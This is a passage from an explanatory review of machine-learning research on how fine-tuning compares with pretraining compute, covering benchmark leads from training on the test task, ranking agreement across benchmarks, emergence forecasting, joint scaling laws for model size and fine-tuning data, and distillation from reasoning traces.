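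In a second experiment, the researchers reproduced the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same task data for one pass. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Training on the test task is therefore enough to explain the lead, although the experiment can't show what the newer models' developers did.

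Differences between model families also narrowed. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing, while Qwen 1.5 outscored Llama 2 at equal compute. Afterwards, the three families followed similar curves. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, a much larger model trained with similar compute on far less data. For these models, 6ND was a good predictor of the score after fine-tuning. Microsoft's Phi models, which had looked very efficient on the leaderboard, were not among the 56 models tested.

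### How well compute predicts the level and the gain

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and estimated where scores began to rise at each point. Separately, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to log compute and calculated R², the share of the variance in accuracy that the line explains.

| Benchmark | Examples seen | Scores begin to rise at (FLOPs) | Variance explained by compute |
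|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 52% |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 67% |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 78% |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 86% |

The rise from 63% to 95% is the clearest evidence that compute predicts the level a model reaches after fine-tuning, but part of the rise comes from using a straight line. Before fine-tuning, many small models score no better than guessing whatever their compute, so scores stay flat before they climb, and a straight line fits that pattern badly. The earlier formula allows for the flat stretch and explained 94% of the variance in MMLU scores even before fine-tuning, though it covered all 56 models and also used their dates. Fine-tuning therefore extended an existing relationship with compute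 to models trained with about 23 times less of it, whose differences didn't show in their scores before fine-tuning.

An R² of 95% also allows prediction errors large enough to matter in practice. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the typical error is 2.7 points.

Compute predicted the gain from fine-tuning much less well than it predicted the final score. In a further analysis, the researchers used compute and whether a model was newer or older to predict both its final score and its change in score. Together, they explained 93% of the variance in final MMLU scores but only 53% of the variance in the changes. For GSM8K, the figures were 76% and 50%. At equal compute, newer models gained 7.1 fewer points than older ones on MMLU and 16.8 fewer on GSM8K.

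The shift in the starting point helps explain why more pretraining compute can go with a larger, equal or smaller gain from fine-tuning, depending on which models are compared. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the compute at which MMLU scores start to rise above chance from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and leaves the slope unchanged. A model below the new starting point gains nothing, because it scores at chance both before and after fine-tuning. Between the two starting points, the gain grows with compute. Above the old one, the gain is the same for every model. If fine-tuning also made the slope less steep, the gain would shrink with compute above the old starting point.

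A newer model that gains two points may have reached the limit of what its pretraining supports, or it may already have had equivalent training. Earlier training alone can explain a small gain. The older models that received task data twice gained a lot from the first round of fine-tuning and little from the second, with no change in pretraining compute. A small gain is therefore weak evidence of a limit on ability unless researchers know what the pretraining data contained.

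### Knowing an answer and handling the format

MMLU questions list four lettered options, and the model has to choose a letter. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) normally use cloze evaluation, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. For a question about the largest planet, the software would calculate the probability the model assigns to "Jupiter" as a continuation, do the same for "Mars" and the other candidates, and take the most probable as the model's answer.

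Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same questions in both formats. The table gives the size of the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The newer models' advantage was mostly skill at answering multiple-choice questions by letter, and fine-tuning gave the older models the same skill. If the advantage had come from greater knowledge or memorised test questions, it should have appeared in the cloze format too.

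The content of the training data also suggests that most of the gain on MMLU is elicitation. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that the MMLU training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while MMLU tests general knowledge. Practice at finding answers in a passage can hardly teach a model the facts of law or medicine that MMLU tests. This argument is weaker for GSM8K, because the 600,000 mathematics examples used for fine-tuning could teach methods as well as format.

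*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) looks inside models for signs of elicitation. It compares LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, with a "shift adapter". The shift adapter learns one list of numbers for each layer and adds that same list to the model's internal state for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 62.0% for the original models, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. Since the shift is identical for every question, the ability to tell one question from another must come entirely from the original network.

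This supports elicitation but doesn't prove it. The researchers also trained models on arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have supplied, such as a made-up lookup table. On those rules, the part of LoRA's change that was the same for all inputs kept 74% of the gain, compared with 85% on the ordinary tasks. But a shift adapter trained directly on the arbitrary rules did as well as LoRA, so even a constant shift can store some new information.

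### Harder benchmarks and newer models

Fine-tuning on the same data nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, but not on every benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on five benchmarks from the later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, without adapting the training data. The newer models' lead almost disappeared on GPQA (from 1.4 points to 0.2) and MuSR (from 1.5 to 0.0). A larger lead remained on BBH (from 2.5 to 1.5), MMLU-Pro (from 3.6 to 2.4) and MATH Level 5 (from 1.6 to 1.3). The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant.

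The training data may have been a poor match for these two tests. Most of the multiple-choice examples had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten, so the models had little practice at choosing letters after D. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The MATH problems contain far more formal notation than the mathematics examples in the training data. Newer models may also really be better at these harder tasks. Better-matched training data would help settle the question.

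The models are also old. The newest are from June 2024, and the largest pretraining run, for Llama 2 70B, used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a 45th of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. Developers have since put more effort into midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on carefully chosen data. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares several midtraining mixes of 100 billion tokens each. Between the first and fifth rounds of development, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after SFT, on a different set of tests, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Better midtraining data thus raised scores after SFT without adding tokens. The SFT was general, though, so some of the improvement might disappear if each model first trained on the test tasks.

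### Predicting when an ability will appear

An ability is called emergent if models show no sign of it until some scale and then improve quickly. One explanation for the sudden improvement is that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. When they fine-tuned the models, the rise began in much smaller ones. If fine-tuning shifts that starting point predictably, researchers could fine-tune small models to forecast how larger ones will perform without fine-tuning.

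Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed such a forecast. They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. At equal loss, models of different sizes performed alike, both before and after fine-tuning. More fine-tuning data moved the point of emergence further towards weaker models, following the formula

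E(D) = k(log D)^a + c

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and c are fitted values. To forecast emergence without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the handful of solved examples in a few-shot prompt, in effect treating the prompt as a tiny training set.

They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and checked it against the two larger models. Every forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. (Nats are the units of loss, and a drop of 0.1 means giving each correct next token about 10% more probability.) The researchers then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could forecast emergence. On MMLU, they could do so from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability.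 The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted emergence 0.15 nats beyond that model, equivalent to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast without training such a model on the same data. An error of 0.1 nats is a wide margin at this scale, where 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion.

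The point at which an ability emerges may vary between pretraining runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tests Pythia models, pretrained from ten random starting points at each size, on very simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, and some small models never acquired them. A forecast based on one pretraining run may therefore miss this variation.

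These results suggest a limit for the weakest models. Below the shifted point of emergence, fine-tuning taught them little beyond which answers were common. But the limit depended on the amount of fine-tuning data as well as on pretraining. Snell and colleagues could not say whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced or brings out an ability the model already has.

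### Rankings across many benchmarks

The 56-model study focused on two benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 24 benchmarks and 61 models, including both base and instruction-tuned versions. Their method, which they call train-before-test, fine-tunes each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

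The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It improved most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with no answer options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

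Principal component analysis, the method used in the leaderboard studies, gave a similar result. The first component explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. After fine-tuning, this component increased with pretraining compute, so compute is a likely main source of the shared ranking, but other influences could contribute. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) names data quality, architecture and optimisation choices as other possible influences, and calls the nature of the dominant factor an open question.

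The ranking was largely visible before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created it. The researchers measured how well each base model predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had been released. Ranking the models by this measure matched their later fine-tuned rankings with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores. Prediction quality may be a better guide than compute to what fine-tuning will achieve, since it also reflects how well developers used their compute, but the study did not compare the two directly.

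Some of the study's choices made agreement more likely. The researchers dropped six benchmarks for anomalies, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve, which removed some of the cases where fine-tuning works least well. They tested the models zero-shot before fine-tuning, and few-shot prompts might have reduced the initial disagreement. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice.

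### When the choice of training data matters

Identical fine-tuning makes a comparison fair only if the examples suit all the models equally well. Wang and Heckel object that the choice of examples makes a large difference for reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. They conclude that a comparison between models would also depend on the dataset. That is plausible, but they tested only one model, and the ranking would not change if a dataset raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount.

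Their alternative replaces SFT with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. In the first stage, the model trains on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. The second stage uses no answer key, so any improvement has to come from what the model can already do. When the researchers trained models on half of MATH500, the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other, which suggests that they were not simply overfitting to the questions. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91.

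Giving every model the same fine-tuning also shrank the apparent benefit of earlier post-training. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same two-stage training, the gap almost vanished. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning had led its base model by 49.4 points on MATH500. That lead fell to 5.8 points, mainly because the base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. The initial scores came from the original papers, so differences in testing may explain some of the change.

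One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead over its base model. The tests limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of a model that reasons at length, so its real advantage could be larger. Familiarity with the task explains most of the gains that Wang and Heckel examined, but it doesn't explain this one, and neither does pretraining compute, which was the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and its base model.

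## Experiments that compare more fine-tuning data with a larger base model

Fine-tuning different base models on the same data shows how much the base model matters, but not whether more data would let a weak base model catch up with a strong one. To find that out, researchers vary both the amount of data and the base model and compare how much each improves benchmark scores.

### Imitating ChatGPT

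In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The experiments used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

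Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's responses equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But more imitation data left scores flat or lowered them on benchmarks of academic knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and factual recall (Natural Questions), while a larger base model raised them. The imitation model had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model.

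The researchers also built a narrow dataset by giving ChatGPT ten examples from Natural Questions and having it generate 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows the resulting scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

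After being fine-tuned on the narrow data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untuned 13-billion-parameter model. But in this case the larger model gained more from the same data (7 points, compared with 5), so its lead grew from 3 points to 5 when both were fine-tuned.

Scoring may explain part of the damage from the broad data. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because MMLU and HumanEval use other scoring methods and did not improve either. The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of base model size, because GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in their training data and design as well. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they used size as a stand-in for overall quality.

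### More examples of one task

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on the GSM8K training set of math word problems and on smaller portions of it, down to one thirty-second. Each doubling of the number of examples added about the same number of points to a model's score. Better base models gained fewer points per doubling and needed more examples before fine-tuning beat prompting the base model with eight solved problems.

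The table gives results for the full training set. The first score comes from the eight-example prompt. The compute figures come from applying the 6ND formula to Meta's published token counts.

| Base model | Compute (FLOPs) | Prompted score | Fine-tuned score | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.2 × 10²² | 11.0% | 35.9% | 24.9 | 28% |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 17.8% | 43.0% | 25.2 | 31% |
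| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 14.6% | 41.6% | 27.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.7% | 50.0% | 21.3 | 30% |
| LLaMA 33B | 2.8 × 10²³ | 35.6% | 54.6% | 19.0 | 30% |

The fine-tuned score follows pretraining compute closely. LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B used almost equal compute, the first with more parameters and the second with more tokens, and their fine-tuned scores differed by 1.4 points. The two strongest models gained fewer points from fine-tuning, but it removed about 30% of the errors for all five, so whether better models gain less depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. The five models come from two closely related families, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

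Yuan and colleagues then enlarged the dataset without writing new problems. They used fine-tuned models to solve each training problem many times and kept the correct solutions that used different calculations. Pooling these from several models gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on this pool raised LLaMA 7B's score from 35.9% to 49.3%. Llama 2 13B, which was pretrained with 3.7 times as much compute, had scored slightly higher after fine-tuning on the original data.

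Training on the pool also shrank the advantage of longer pretraining. Llama 2 7B had seen twice as many tokens as LLaMA 7B and led it by 5.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 1.0 point after training on the pool. At 13 billion parameters, the lead fell from 7.0 points to 3.3. Yuan and colleagues suggest that with enough fine-tuning data, parameter count would predict the score better than pretraining loss does. If so, the compute used to pretrain on extra tokens would matter less as the fine-tuning data improved. But Llama 2 13B reached 55.4% after training on the same pool, so better data did not close the gap between small and large models.

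### A joint law for model size and data

To calculate how much extra fine-tuning data would match the benefit of a larger model, researchers need a formula that includes both data and model size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied the leaderboard, provide one in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They pretrained their own models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one set on English and German and the other on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned the models to translate or summarise, using datasets of 8,000 to 25 million examples.

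They fitted this law:

L = A · X^(−α) · D_f^(−β) + E

- L is the loss on unseen examples of the task.
- X is the size of the base model, or in a separate fit the number of pretraining tokens.
- D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples.
- α and β measure how quickly the loss falls as X and D_f grow.
- E is the loss that remains however large X and D_f become, and A sets the overall scale.

The researchers fitted the law on smaller models and datasets and tested it on the largest ones, which they had held out. The predictions were mostly accurate, but they failed for some of the 16-billion-parameter models, particularly the English–Chinese one, whose pretraining had been unstable.

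The exchange rate follows directly. Suppose one developer makes the base model ten times larger and another keeps the model and multiplies the fine-tuning data by k. They reach the same loss when

A · (10X)^(−α) · D_f^(−β) + E = A · X^(−α) · (kD_f)^(−β) + E

Canceling the common terms leaves 10^(−α) = k^(−β), so k = 10^(α/β). Matching a model twice as large requires k = 2^(α/β). The next table shows the results for full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, and for LoRA, which trains only a small added set.

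| Task and method | α | β | Data to match a doubled model | Data to match a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times | 2,900 times |
| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times | 28,000 times |
| English–Chinese, full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4 times | 270 times |
| Summarisation, full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8 times | 570 times |
| Summarisation, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times | 4,600 times |

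On these tasks, it therefore takes a great deal of fine-tuning data to match the gain from a larger base model. A developer with 100,000 German sentence pairs would need 290 million to match the gain from a tenfold larger model, but the whole English–German dataset has only 4.5 million. The supply of examples is a bigger obstacle than the compute needed to train on them. At 100 tokens a pair, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 290 million pairs would take about 1% of the compute needed to pretrain a model ten times its size on the study's 283 billion tokens.

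The figures for doubling model size are more reliable than those for a tenfold increase. In full fine-tuning for English–German, the largest dataset was only 45 times the smallest, so the factor of 11 for doubling is within the tested range, but the factor of 2,900 for a tenfold increase is far outside it. Because α/β is an exponent, small errors in α or β can also change the result substantially. A β reported as 0.15 could be anything from 0.145 to 0.155 before rounding, which alone moves the tenfold figure between about 3,900 and 2,300. For English–Chinese with LoRA, where β is just 0.025, the formula gives a tenfold figure of 2.5 trillion, which is too large to take literally.

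### Larger models, longer pretraining and the floor

The law has a separate exponent for pretraining tokens, which is smaller than the one for model size in every setting. With full fine-tuning for English–German, the token exponent is 0.21, so pretraining on ten times as many tokens helps as much as using 25 times as much fine-tuning data. Making the model ten times larger helps as much as using 2,900 times as much. Both changes multiply pretraining compute by ten. If these exponents are right, compute is an incomplete predictor of the fine-tuned result, because the result also depends on how the developer divides that compute between model size and pretraining tokens.

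The test probably understates the value of more pretraining tokens. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, which they acknowledge are a poor substitute for complete runs. That model had been trained on at least 84 tokens per parameter by the first checkpoint, so it may have had less to gain from more text than a larger model would. Yuan and colleagues compared separate, complete runs and found that LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B nearly tied, which suggests a smaller difference between the benefits of parameters and tokens.

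The form of the law matters too. Because it multiplies the two terms, enough fine-tuning data would bring any model, however small, down to the same floor E. Pretraining would then affect the price of a good result without limiting what is possible. The researchers also tried a formula that adds the terms:

L = A · X^(−α) + B · D_f^(−β) + E

With the additive formula, a small model can never get below A · X^(−α) + E, however much data it receives, as would happen if pretraining set a hard limit. The two formulas predicted the held-out results about equally well. For model size, the average error on English–German was 0.0048 with the multiplicative formula and 0.0079 with the additive one, while on summarisation it was 0.014 and 0.013 respectively. These experiments therefore show that making up for a smaller model takes a lot more fine-tuning data, but they don't show whether it eventually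 becomes impossible.

### A 2026 sweep on business tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge repeated the comparison with newer models in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They used four customer datasets, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. A model drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed a test agreed with the customer.

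For the effect of model size, they fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for one pass. The loss followed a saturating power law:

L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that even an infinitely large model would have after the same fine-tuning. The exponent α was between 0.31 and 0.40 for LoRA and between 0.40 and 0.51 for full fine-tuning. At α = 0.4, making the model ten times larger removes 60% of the loss above L∞. Six points are too few to estimate an exponent precisely. On the security data with LoRA, for example, the estimate was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.64.

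They trained LoRA models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security, and these percentages were nearly the same for all three model sizes. If loss follows a power law with no floor, these cuts imply exponents β of about 0.20 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues' exponents for translation and summarisation ranged from 0.015 to 0.081 across LoRA and their other low-parameter method, so leasing responded unusually well to data.

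When two models' losses fall by the same percentage, the model that started with the lower loss has the smaller absolute improvement. For example, a 20% cut lowers a loss of 0.50 by 0.10 but a loss of 0.40 by only 0.08. Equal percentages fit the multiplying formula somewhat better than the adding one, which predicts equal absolute improvements and therefore larger percentages for larger models. But between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the two formulas' predictions may differ too little for this test to separate them.

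In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than training on 5,000 examples for twice as many passes, by 16% on average. A developer who runs out of examples therefore can't make up the difference by training for longer.

The sweep included three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30.5 billion parameters but used only 3.3 billion per token, and after fine-tuning its loss matched that of an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. Pretraining compute depends mainly on the parameters in use, so the ordinary model would need about 2.6 times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens. Architecture can therefore change how pretraining compute relates to the fine-tuned result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mixture-of-experts model had already been instruction-tuned.

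The ordinary models may already have had some fine-tuning too. Before the experiment began, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 78% on the instruction-following test IFEval, close to the leaderboard boundary of 82.8% for post-trained models at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The sweep may therefore measure what further fine-tuning adds to models that have already been fine-tuned.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher score

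Both of these laws predict loss, while most of the evidence about pretraining compute concerns benchmark accuracy. Loss can fall without accuracy rising, because it is averaged over every token of the reference answer and most of those tokens are ordinary wording. For example, on a 100-token solution, a model might have an average loss of 0.30 on the first 99 tokens and assign the correct final number a probability of 30%, which is a loss of 1.20. Its average loss over the whole solution is then 0.309. If fine-tuning on similar solutions lowers the loss on the wording to 0.24 but doesn't change the probability of the correct number, the average falls by 19% with no gain in accuracy.

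A small improvement in predicting the crucial tokens can produce a large jump in accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right, it has about a 35% chance of a correct answer. At 95% per step, the chance is about 60%. The same reduction in loss can therefore raise one model's benchmark score much more than another's.

O'Neill and colleagues trained models on the same 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. Loss on unseen examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while an AI judge's scores for the models' answers held steady or improved. Among the untuned models, Llama had a lower loss than Qwen of similar size on some tasks but received lower scores. Loss predicted the scores better when the base model, dataset and method stayed the same and only the training settings changed.

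In Zhang and colleagues' study, models with lower loss usually produced better output. Across model sizes, the correlation between loss and output quality was between −0.89 and −0.995 in eight of nine settings, where −1 means that lower loss always goes with better output. For full fine-tuning on English–German translation, it was only −0.18. The exchange rate of 2,900 comes from that setting, so it is a poor guide to how much data would make the translations equally good.

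Fine-tuning can also lower scores on benchmarks that differ from the training task. In the Baseten experiments, it raised judged scores on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for three of the four datasets, but on average it lowered scores on each of the other tasks by 0.05 to 0.44. The loss on the trained task doesn't show these drops, just as crowd workers' ratings didn't show that the ChatGPT imitations' benchmark scores had stayed flat.

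### Evidence that data can be worth more than size

Raghavendra and colleagues, whose comparison of preference and correctness appeared earlier, give the strongest evidence that fine-tuning data keeps paying off in accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, which require combining several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

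P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a fitted value. The results were more regular in mathematics, coding and multihop questions than in instruction following. The kind of example mattered as well. On multihop questions, a Llama 3 8B model scored 36% after 1,000 examples of that task and 21% after the 1,000 general examples from LIMA.

Unlike Yuan and colleagues' formula, this one predicts that better models gain more points when the data doubles. Under a power law with b = 5, each doubling multiplies accuracy by 1.15, which raises a model at 40% to 46% and a model at 60% to 69%. Raghavendra and colleagues reported that larger models improved faster with more data, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that better models improved more slowly, though both groups tested GSM8K.

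The two studies don't settle the conflict. Raghavendra and colleagues did few training runs at 70 billion parameters because of the cost, so their curves are least certain for the largest models. A power law in accuracy also can't hold as accuracy nears 100%, since a model at 60% would pass 100% after four more doublings. Larger models may gain more while they have plenty of room to improve and less as they approach the ceiling.

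These steady gains are consistent with an advantage from pretraining, because a base model that was better at a task with few fine-tuning examples remained better as more were added.

Fine-tuning is much more valuable in some comparisons. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* uses human preferences to estimate InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 demonstrations gave a larger improvement over a well-prompted GPT-3 than a 30-fold increase in model size did. Reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. By this measure, the two steps together were equivalent to using over 3,900 times more compute.

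The figure for preferences is so high partly because InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was designed to improve human preference, and partly because scale does little to make an untuned model follow instructions. If a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of g points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(g/s). A 10-point gain is then equivalent to 3.2 times the compute on a test where s is 20, and 100 times on a test where s is 5. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that fine-tuning raises the score a lot or that extra pretraining raises it very little.

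WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser, improved more from using eight times more demonstrations than from increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters. By the English–German exponents for full fine-tuning, matching such an increase in model size would take about 8,000 times more data. The likely reason for the difference is that GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser at any size, so the demonstrations taught a procedure that a larger base model would also have lacked. The full dataset had only about 6,200 demonstrations, and the first few thousand examples of a new procedure probably teach the most.

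Google trained its PaLM models further on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text to make Minerva. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on competition mathematics, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67. On GSM8K and the science questions in MMLU, the estimated gain was only about 5. This further training took about 10% of the pretraining compute, far more than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it is closer to a second round of pretraining on better-chosen text. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from stronger models is a way to seek the same kind of improvement with less compute.

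### Base and instruction-tuned models side by side

The last results compare finished models. Munjal and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The table shows each tuned model's lead over its base model in points, with 20 attempts allowed per problem. The GSM8K prompts included eight solved examples, and the MATH-500 figures come from Math-Verify, the grader that was more tolerant of formatting for several models.

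| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | +7.4 | +30.6 |
| SmolLM 3B | −3.2 | +11.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | −3.9 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | −2.1 | −0.4 |

The tuned models' lead on MATH-500 is generally smaller for larger models. It also shrinks within each family, from 30.6 to 3.6 points for Llama and from 5.2 to −0.8 for Qwen, so differences between developers can't fully explain the trend. On GSM8K, the three largest base models all beat their tuned versions. These base models already solved at least 95% of the problems, so tuning had almost no room to improve their scores.

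The sampling method favoured the base models. Each base model's 20 attempts began with different tokens, while the researchers sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model almost always chooses its most likely token. Many of a tuned model's 20 attempts must have been nearly identical, so its score was closer to pass@1 than to a true pass@20.

The shrinking lead is therefore better evidence about what large base models can do than about how much fine-tuning helps a user who asks only once. To measure whether that benefit also shrinks as models get larger, researchers would need to test the base and fine-tuned versions on single attempts with the same sampling method.

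## How far reasoning traces can lift a model of fixed pretraining compute

In most of the experiments so far, models were fine-tuned on ordinary answers, and a larger base model usually helped more than extra examples did. Reasoning traces provide the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on how much fine-tuning can improve a given base model. Fine-tuning on them took a 1.5-billion-parameter model past GPT-4o in competition mathematics, but they help less on other kinds of test and can make the smallest models worse.

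### How a student learns from a teacher's traces

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces is supervised fine-tuning in which the training answers include the reasoning. A teacher model, usually one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, generates reasoning traces and final answers for thousands of questions. Researchers discard the traces they consider poor, then train the student model to predict the remaining traces and their final answers, one token at a time.

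Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest method that works. Yang's dissertation cites this run as evidence that abilities come from pretraining. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write a trace for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces but not requiring correct answers.

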